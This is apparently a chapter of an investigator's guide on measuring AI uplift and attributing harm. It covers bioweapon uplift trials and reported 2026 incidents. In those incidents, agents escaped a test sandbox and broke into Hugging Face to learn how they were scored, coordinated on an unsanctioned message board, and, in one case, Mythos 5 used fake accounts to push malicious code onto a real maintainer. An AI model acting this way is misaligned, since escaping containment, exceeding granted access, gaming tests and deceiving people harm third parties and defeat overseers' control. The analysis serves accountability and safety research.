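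A provider could make each model's uplift look small by comparing it only with its predecessor. Suppose each of five successive models raises the success rate by a fifth. Compared with its predecessor, each has a relative risk of 1.2, and the formula gives a minimum of 17%. Compared with the tools people had before the first model, the fifth has a relative risk of about 2.5 and a minimum of 60%. No single release looks important, although together they have made the task far easier. Using a fixed baseline avoids this problem. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023.

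The best comparison depends on who is asking. A regulator who wants to know how AI has affected a kind of crime should compare against the internet without AI or against a fixed year. That comparison is also closer to California's exclusion for public information, which does not count answers from other foundation models. An investigator who wants to know whether one model made a difference to one offender should compare against whatever that person would otherwise have used. If he had a rival's chatbot open in another tab, the bottom row is the right comparison. A report can give both results if it names the comparison used for each.

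Keeping a comparison group free of AI has become difficult because search engines now put AI answers above their results and volunteers can use a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported some use of AI. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. Heavier use would matter, because secret use of a helpful model nearly always makes it look less useful than it is. If a model doubles success from 20% to 40% and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it, that group's rate rises to 25%. The relative risk then falls from 2 to 1.6, and the minimum share from 50% to 38%.

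### What the trials have found

The first well-known trials found little uplift. In early 2024, OpenAI compared GPT-4 plus the internet with the internet alone, among 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack on paper and found no significant difference either (p = 0.64). These results are dated, since developers replaced the models long ago.

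Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 had a different result. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, a technical primer, gives average scores of 25% ± 13% with the internet alone and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.8 for stronger protections but decided that 2.53 was close enough to switch them on as a precaution. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers, listed this trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. An investigator whose case involves another company's model may therefore have no trial of that model to use.

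Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices, who could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for part of the study, Claude Opus 4. With the models, their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with models beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that both groups answered. The models often did better on their own, which suggests that the novices didn't use them to their full potential. The design was weaker than the headline result implies, because although the researchers assigned the people doing the coding tasks at random, the ten people who did the written tasks alternated between working with models and without.

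Hong and colleagues tested much the same generation of models in a physical laboratory, with the safety classifiers off. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, as did four of the 77 who also had models (5.2%). The relative risk is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data) of 0.24 to 2.62.

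This result does not show that models were useless in the laboratory, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but there were only nine successes in total. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to AI models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest sign of benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI models and 55.3% without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, except among people who attended nearly every session.

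The two studies are probably compatible, although their results seem to conflict. Answering a hard question about a virus mostly takes knowledge, which models have plenty of. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and careful observation, and participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner could not easily spot these errors. An investigator should therefore match the study to the step in question, because a trial of planning provides some evidence about an offender's plan but rather little about whether he could carry it out.

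Smaller laboratory pilots add only a little evidence. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no uplift, but all of them did surprisingly well, whether or not they had a model.

Newer models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, though the trials have become harder to compare. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and graders looked for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the whole procedure fail. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and ten using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial that gave them an extra day. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than an internet-only group of just six people.

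The crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5 produced a stronger sign of uplift. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams that included a plant-disease specialist. Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Neither exercise had a group without the model, so neither gives a relative risk.

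Expert ratings fill some of the gap, but the panels are small. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's conclusion that the model cannot replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon depends mostly on such exercises. That test is demanding, and a model can fail it while still providing uplift to many people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts in its August 2026 risk report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors.

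Trials of fraud and persuasion are easier to apply because the outcome is often yes or no. In a 2024 phishing experiment with 101 participants, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues found that 54% clicked a link in emails that AI had written without human help, compared with 12% for generic scam emails, a relative risk of 4.5. Emails written by human experts also had a 54% click rate, so the relative risk compared with a skilled fraudster is 1. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater (confidence interval 26% to 161%). Both experiments used models that are now well out of date.

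### From a relative risk to one case

If a case resembles a good trial, an investigator can use the trial's relative risk (RR) to calculate a minimum probability that the model caused the harm in that case. The formula, (RR − 1)/RR, gives 29% for a relative risk of 1.4, 50% for 2 and 60% for 2.5.

These are only minimums because bad answers may also cause people to fail who would have succeeded alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another small pilot, in which the AI confused volunteers by giving them false details about the laboratory's equipment.

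The trial's interval has to go through the same formula. For the pooled result of Hong and colleagues:

- The central estimate of 1.42 gives 30%.
- The upper end of 2.62 gives 62%.
- The lower end of 0.74 gives a negative number, and since a probability cannot be negative, the minimum is zero.

So the minimum itself could be anywhere from 0% to 62%. The true figure could be higher than 62%, because there is usually no useful upper limit when successes are rare. Four people completed the core tasks with models, and given the trial's results, it is possible that all four would have failed without them.

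Common outcomes allow a narrower range. In the cell-growing task, about 45 of every 100 people failed with only the internet, while 69 of every 100 succeeded with models. At most 45 of those 69 (65%) can have needed the models, since only about 45 would have failed without them. At least 14 (20%) did, since that is the difference between the two groups' success rates. A trial of this size can't give a much narrower range than 20% to 65% for one person, even before allowing for sampling error.

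### Scores and odds are not probabilities

The formula works only with the probability that an event happened. The 2.53 for Opus 4 is a ratio of average scores, so the 60% that the formula produces from it is meaningless, even though it looks convincing.

A hypothetical trial with five people in each group shows why. Those without the model score 10, 15, 20, 35 and 45, and those with it score 45, 55, 60, 70 and 85. The averages are 25 and 63, as in the real trial. Suppose a plan works only if it reaches a certain score.

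| Mark a plan needs to work | Successes without the model | Successes with it | Relative risk | Minimum share that needed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 40 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 | 80% |
| 90 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | None | None |

The ratio of scores is the same in every row, but it can't be converted into a probability without knowing what score a working plan needs. The bottom row is plausible. In the Mythos Preview trial, even the best protocol had two critical failures, so by the trial's own standard no group produced one that would work. The model improved the plans, but relative risk could not be calculated because there were no measured successes.

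Treating an odds ratio as a relative risk causes a smaller error that is easier to miss. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a relative risk of roughly 3.5. The formula gives 71% for that relative risk, but would give 76% if 4.16 were used instead. The gap widens when success is common. If half the novices' answers had been right without models, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise to about 81%. That is a relative risk of 1.6, for which the formula gives a minimum of 38%.

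The 71% is the minimum share of correct test answers that depended on having the models, averaged over many questions. It is not the chance that a criminal needed the models.

### Volunteers and offenders

The average for a group can be badly wrong for everyone in it. Suppose half the people in a trial are skilled. They succeed 80% of the time without the model and 84% with it. The other half are beginners, who succeed 2% of the time without it and 10% with it. Overall, the model raises the success rate from 41% to 47%, and the formula gives a minimum of 13%. The minimum is 5% for a skilled person and 80% for a beginner. An investigator who knows from the logs that the offender asked very basic questions should not use 13%.

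Real trials seldom have enough participants to split the results like this. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more, such as those with more experience in biology or AI. They found none, but could check only the cell-growing task.

Offenders also differ from volunteers in ways no subgroup analysis can capture. Hong's volunteers earned an hourly wage and stopped when the session ended. They had a fully equipped laboratory, and the rules barred them from asking anyone for help. An offender may have no laboratory, but he may have a chemist friend and two years to keep trying. The friend's help would make the model less necessary, and the lack of equipment might make the model's advice useless.

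Trials also assign access to the model at random, and some participants barely use it, whereas an offender chose to use it. In Hong's trial, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The trial's average probably understates how much the model helped an offender who turned to it because he was stuck, and overstates how much it helped one who used it out of laziness. An investigator can't tell which applies from the length of the log, since Hong's heavier users did no better at growing cells than the lighter ones.

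*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration" of people, task and model. Before using a trial's percentage in a report, an investigator should confirm that the trial matches the case on the model version, whether safeguards were on, the user's skill, the step the model helped with, and what the user would otherwise have turned to, though few cases will match on all five.

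### Using uplift studies in a report

When a trial is a poor match for the case, it can still show that a contribution is plausible, which is useful if a provider insists that its model could not have helped. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reaches a similar view of the developers' own tests. It finds that the tests show AI-assisted biological attacks are plausible in a broad sense, but are not strong evidence that amateurs could carry one out. When the match is good and the outcome was success or failure, the report can add a range, along with the trial's interval and the comparison group.

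No trial can show that this offender needed the model. A trial that finds no significant effect also can't rule out that the model helped the offender, particularly if the trial is as small as most of these.

Both sides in the case of the Ghent cinema attack might misuse the research. The provider's lawyers cite the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which people with models did slightly worse than people without them, and argue that chatbots do not help novices in the real world. But the trial tested models from 2025 on a biology task, and its interval includes a more than doubled chance of success. The victims' families cite 2.53, convert it to 60%, and argue that the attacker more likely than not needed the model. But that conversion requires a ratio of success rates, and 2.53 is a ratio of marks.

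The card for Mythos 5 is closer to the case because it covers chemical weapons. It reports significant uplift for non-experts compared with a group that had only the internet. However, the non-experts' plans were plausible only on paper, and the testers generally used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. These results support saying that the model plausibly contributed to the harm, but not assigning a percentage to its contribution.

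The conversation log, which shows the model correcting the man's method, is much better evidence than any of this. A report might put it like this:

Published trials make it plausible that a current model could help someone without chemical training. None of them tested this model with its safeguards on or measured the chance of completing an attack, so we do not use them to estimate a percentage. We find that the model contributed, because it corrected an error that would have made the method fail. We cannot determine whether the user would have found the correction elsewhere.

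If the police later find a chemistry textbook in his flat with the right page marked, the investigator should rewrite the last sentence but can leave the other three unchanged.

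## Judging incidents in which an AI agent acted without instruction

In the Ghent cinema case, a man planned an attack and a model helped him. In July 2026, by contrast, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, without any person telling them to.

Causation is easier to establish than usual when an agent acts by itself, because its command is the harmful act and a log normally records it. In the stroke case, an investigator had to work out what a woman did with an answer she had read. The break-in meets the but-for test because it would not have happened without the agents' commands.

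In these cases, people make their decisions before the agent acts, when they set the task, turn off a filter or leave a network connection open. Those decisions are also causes under the NESS test, and a report should list them. But they don't come between the model and the harm, so a developer can't use them to argue that someone else's choice broke the causal chain. The disputes of 2026 were instead about whether the harm was grave enough to report, whether the law covers a model still under test, and why the agents acted as they did.

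### What happened in 2026, and who reported it

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The company disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it. OpenAI had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Staff had turned off the filters that normally block such work and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

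METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, revised part of that account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, rather than stealing the answers.

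OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office. California officials considered it below the threshold of their own reporting law, but on 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit is mostly about blame, since OpenAI has already said that its agents carried out the attack and the state will hardly need to prove that the company's models were involved.

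In the spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a discussion forum. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, says OpenAI did not report the incident. OpenAI probably did file, since The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* also reports the filing and attributes the news to the Commission.

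The same Euractiv article is mainly about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

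Other developers had similar incidents:

- Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems on four occasions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an evaluation partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.
- Google announced in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test. It had guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test, as Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports.
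- An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one when the copy failed to load. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself.
- In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents it was testing had acted against real people. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no harm.

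Developers can also miss such incidents in their own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access. In August, staff who were assembling transcripts for METR found a fourth case, from January, in a set that the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that finds one seven months after it happened isn't automatically late in reporting it, though it may have to explain why it took so long to detect.

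### Incidents that may not be grave enough

The break-in at Hugging Face caused no deaths or power grid failures, and it does not fit easily into any of the four kinds of harm in the EU AI Act's definition. But OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so it could file under the Code's extra category for serious cybersecurity breaches. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* shows that the Commission's reporting template has the same category. A developer that had not signed the Code could have argued that the Act itself did not require a report.

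The wiki incident is harder to classify. Hennis checks it against the definition and finds no death, no disruption of infrastructure, no apparent breach of fundamental-rights law and nothing close to serious harm to property. Nobody has named the provision under which OpenAI filed. OpenAI may have filed anyway because it had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, and because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

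Outsiders also cannot tell whether the report was on time. The Commission will not say when it received the report, and Hennis cites a Reuters article saying that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company commented publicly. They may have told the AI Office long before they told the public.

Euractiv infers from the missing reports that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. If OpenAI did report the wiki, that explanation is not very convincing, because a company with a narrow reading would have left out the wiki too. It seems more likely that OpenAI disputes the facts about RubyGems. Even on the researchers' account, an attempt to exploit a flaw is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Under the Code, a failed attempt would be a near miss, which does not need its own report.

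The test in the Code is whether a company suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to serious harm, and a company that says it "could not confirm" an allegation hasn't said whether it suspects this. The AI Office should therefore ask OpenAI which logs it checked and whether an attack would have appeared in them.

Under the American state laws, the Hugging Face case could count only as the kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena take the elements of that kind in turn:

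- Deception: the agents did get past their restrictions and try to complete the test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means, and public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide it.
- Outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour: this is arguably met. OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks and had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
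- Materially increased catastrophic risk: this is the hardest to show, because financial harm was limited and a single break-in is a long way from mass casualties.

They wrote in July, before METR's investigation. The unsanctioned message board supports the argument that the agents got around OpenAI's controls, which were supposed to keep them apart. It is weaker evidence of deception, which would require some sign that the agents misled OpenAI about what they were doing.

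The clearest deception of the year falls outside these laws for another reason: its target was a software maintainer, and the American wording covers only models that deceive their own developer. Mythos 5 used fake identities in the UK test. According to Out-Law, the legal news service of the firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had never before seen such severe deception aimed at a real person without prompting.

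Arnold and Llerena object to laws that require a report only if an event involved deception or pointed to a greater risk, because a company often can't know either until someone has investigated. The objection is convincing, and it applies more strongly to agents than to chatbots, because the company usually knows on the first day that the agent acted but needs weeks to establish everything else.

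### Whether the law covers a model under test

Most of these incidents happened during tests, and some involved models that were not yet on sale. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market. MLex (2026) points out that the exemption explicitly excludes real-world testing, and that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a closed test and reaches real systems.

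A developer would say that it ran a closed test and that an accident does not turn a closed test into a field trial. The Act's definition of real-world testing supports this argument because it describes a trial conducted outside a laboratory to gather data. A regulator could reply that the law does not regulate closed tests because they affect nobody outside, but that they do once the agents are inside another company's servers. The developer probably has the better argument on the law's wording, and the regulator on its purpose.

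The think tank cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies only to providers of models on the market, so an incident with an unreleased model has no clear reporting channel to the AI Office. This gap will recur because developers run their most demanding tests before release. cep thinks aviation handles this better because its independent accident investigators also cover test flights.

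Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take a position between these in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They argue that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The paper's full title ends with "If We're Lucky", and the facts of the case show how luck could affect whether an incident is reportable. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently already on the market when its agents took part in the attack, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released. If every agent had run on the internal model, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it did not have to report the incident.

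The question of contribution therefore arises again, this time between the two models. Suppose Sol's agents only posted on the message board, and the internal model's agents carried out the entire break-in. The investigator would have to determine whether Sol's posts helped the attack. If a Sol agent supplied a step that the internal model's agents used, Sol's involvement indirectly led to the breach. If the posts made no difference, Sol's involvement was incidental, and a report based on the involvement of a released model would be hard to defend.

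Applying the causal test to each agent separately makes little sense. Removing any one of the 700 agents would probably have changed nothing, just as removing one mill would not have cleaned the creek in the New York sewage case. An investigator should group the agents by model and by what they did, then apply the test to each group.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

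OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission documents about the incidents, but its AI Office judged these insufficient and then asked both companies for more information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Security includes whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

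In November the Commission asked further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and its security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The summary includes no question about whether the agents caused the breaches, presumably because neither company denies it.

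*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January and end in fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

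Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would let the Commission act without first deciding whether either company should have filed an incident report. The research exemption would still be at issue, and the lawyers who doubt that the Act covers internal tests would presumably raise it again.

### Replay

A log can show that an agent attacked without showing why, and the agent's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to the reason. A better method is to run the model again from the start of the task, as often as the budget allows. Investigators can't do the same with people, for example by sending the woman with the blood-thinning tablets back to the evening of 4 June and giving her a different answer.

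This is called replay, and it works like a small randomised trial:

1. Restore the same version of the model, with the same instructions, tools and filters.
2. Replace the real targets with simulated ones, so that nobody gets hurt this time.
3. Run the scenario unchanged many times and count how often the agent does the harmful thing.
4. Change one input and run it the same number of times.
5. Compare the two rates.

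Many runs are necessary because a model's output is partly random, and a single rerun in which no attack occurs proves almost nothing. The figures below are invented.

| Version of the scenario | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| With an added rule never to act outside the test network | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| With the safety filters switched back on | 54 of 200 (27%) |

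The rule reduces the rate from 30% to 6%, so the relative risk without it is 5. By the earlier formula, at least 80% of the attacks in the unchanged version would not have happened with the rule in place. There is no confounding, because the investigator decided which runs got the rule. The filters seem to matter much less. With 200 runs on each side, a gap of three percentage points could easily be chance, so the report should neither call the filters a cause nor rule them out.

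Changing two inputs at once would hide the effect of each. If the investigator had added the rule and switched on the filters together, nobody could tell which had reduced the attacks.

### The UK test as a worked example

In AISI's July test, agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10 runs, out of the 43 it was given, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

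Those conditions explain how the model was able to reach a real maintainer, but not why it tried to deceive him. The most charitable explanation is that the model had a simulated network to attack and mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation. If so, the remedy is to mark the boundary of the test more clearly. A model that attacks people it knows to be real needs a different remedy and is much more worrying outside a laboratory.

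Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the original test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In the replays, as in July, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. The most useful change was telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the attacks had been caused by a mistaken belief that the target was simulated, their rate should have dropped, but it did not (AISI, 2026).

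The model could have disbelieved what it was told. But the researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about situations of this kind, and it often attacked in those where it had answered that an attack would harm real people. That makes an honest mistake a poor explanation, although a model may answer a direct question more carefully than it acts in the middle of a long task. Anthropic, which analysed the July transcripts separately, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

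Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. A developer whose agent wrote "this is only a simulation" before it did damage should therefore not expect that sentence alone to determine how the incident is judged.

In Anthropic's four earlier cases, Claude had some excuse, because the evaluation partner had falsely told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. These cases need their own replay, which could use a true statement in place of the false one. If the break-ins nearly stopped, the false statement would explain most of them, and the partner's mistake would be the main thing to fix. If they continued at the same rate, the model would have the same problem that AISI found.

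### When the model notices the test

A replay is itself a simulation, and a model that recognises this may behave differently than it would in the real world. It will attack less often than it did in the original incident if it behaves better when it suspects a test, and more often if it attacks because it thinks nothing is real.

This already affects how people read the UK results. According to AISI, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Lower attack rates alone can't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict them.

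Researchers can investigate whether suspicion of a test affects a model's behavior by varying how realistic the scenario looks. They make one version look more artificial, for instance with an obviously invented company name, and another look as real as possible, then compare the rates of attacks. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test is not enough, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and the remaining runs may differ from the discarded ones in other ways.

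A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation should not excuse bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat an observed attack as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for incident reports too, since in July the model's reasoning described real people as simulated.

Access is a more practical limit, because only the developer, or someone it allows in, can rerun an unreleased model like the one involved in the Hugging Face incident. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. Rerunning the model could test METR's view of the motive in that incident. The investigator would put the agents in a sandbox they cannot escape and give them the scoring rules at the start of one set of runs and the answers at the start of another. If the scoring rules stopped most of the attacks and the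 answers did not, METR would very likely be right.

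## Attributing harm that is spread over many people

Replay works because an agent's log contains the harmful command and an investigator can run the task again. If a chatbot slightly raises the rate of suicide, fraud or false belief among a billion users, an investigator can't prove it from any single log. They have to compare rates, starting with how often the harm would have happened without the chatbot.

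### Deaths that would have happened anyway

About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among 800 million users, roughly what ChatGPT had each week in late 2025, that comes to 72,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot affects nobody. By November 2026 the product had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). The expected number of deaths is now 108,000. The growth of those two months alone adds 18,000 a year, without the product becoming any more dangerous. (These are rough figures, since suicide rates vary by country and age, and ChatGPT's users are not a cross-section of the world.)

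OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these shares into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. If the first share still holds, it now amounts to 1.8 million people a week. At the worldwide rate, about 2,100 users would die by suicide in the same week. Even if all of them had a conversation with signs of suicidal planning or intent, they would make up only about one in 870 of the people who did.

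OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot, and that catching enough real cases means accepting some false positives. If its system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, they would make up a third of the 0.15%.

Base rates also limit what a collection of case reports can prove. Suppose that one in ten of the users who die had discussed suicide with the chatbot in their last month (an invented figure). There would then be 10,800 such deaths a year, each with a disturbing transcript, even if the chatbot had no effect. Fifty lawsuits therefore can't show that the overall rate has risen, although a single transcript may be strong evidence about the death it relates to.

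A small rise in yearly deaths would be very hard to detect. Chance alone makes a yearly count vary by roughly its square root, which is about 330 for 108,000 deaths. A rise of twice that, or 0.6%, would stand out if somebody knew exactly how many deaths to expect, but nobody does. If the expected number could be wrong by 3% either way, a real rise of 2%, or 2,160 deaths, would fall within that margin of error. Death certificates also don't record chatbot use, so nobody has a count of the deaths that involved it.

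### More harm, or more use?

Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether chatbots had become more dangerous or only more widely used. They estimated that US users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of conversations with bad responses therefore increased by two thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. Simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both had grown. In the remaining simulations, the trend was unclear.

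The totals are probably much too high because the error rates come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that such rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The trend may still hold if the totals were similarly inflated in both years. The study shows how chatbots behaved but does not establish how many people they hurt, because a bad response does not necessarily cause injury.

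### Attributable fraction

The attributable fraction is the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure. If *p* is the share of people exposed and RR is the relative risk,

attributable fraction = *p*(RR − 1) / [1 + *p*(RR − 1)].

About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. If 30% of Americans used a chatbot and using it raised their risk of suicide by 5%, the fraction of suicides attributable to it would be 0.015/1.015, or about 1.5%, which is roughly 720 deaths a year. If the chatbot also prevents some deaths, this calculation gives only the net effect, as does the simple formula for the probability of necessity.

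The main danger is that the relative risk reflects who uses the chatbot rather than how it affects them. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, but 10% of its users are severely depressed, compared with 5% of other people, and severe depression makes suicide ten times as likely. Users would then have 1.31 times the suicide rate of non-users. Putting 1.31 into the formula gives 8.5%, so the chatbot would appear to cause about 4,200 deaths a year despite having no effect.

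This is a realistic worry. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people, nearly all of whom had received a mental-health diagnosis at some point. Most used AI for emotional support at least sometimes, and 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts or a wish to be dead in the past year. The researchers looked for links between people's outcomes and harmful chatbot behaviour, such as discouraging someone from talking to a professional. They adjusted for current distress, suicidal thoughts, self-injury, hospital stays and how much each person used AI. Adjusting for these factors is the right precaution, but it can only remove differences that the survey measured. A single survey also can't easily show whether the distress or the bad conversation came first.

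### Disproportionality in case reports

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they look for an unusual mix of complaints about it. The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the product to the harm, and *b* is the number of other reports about that product. The letters *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other products.

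Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about one chatbot and 800 about its rivals. Delusions are described in 30 of the chatbot's reports (15%) and 40 of the rivals' (5%), so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 15% divided by 5%, or 3. Drug-safety staff commonly treat a PRR of 2 or more as a signal worth investigating if there are at least three cases and the result passes a basic statistical test.

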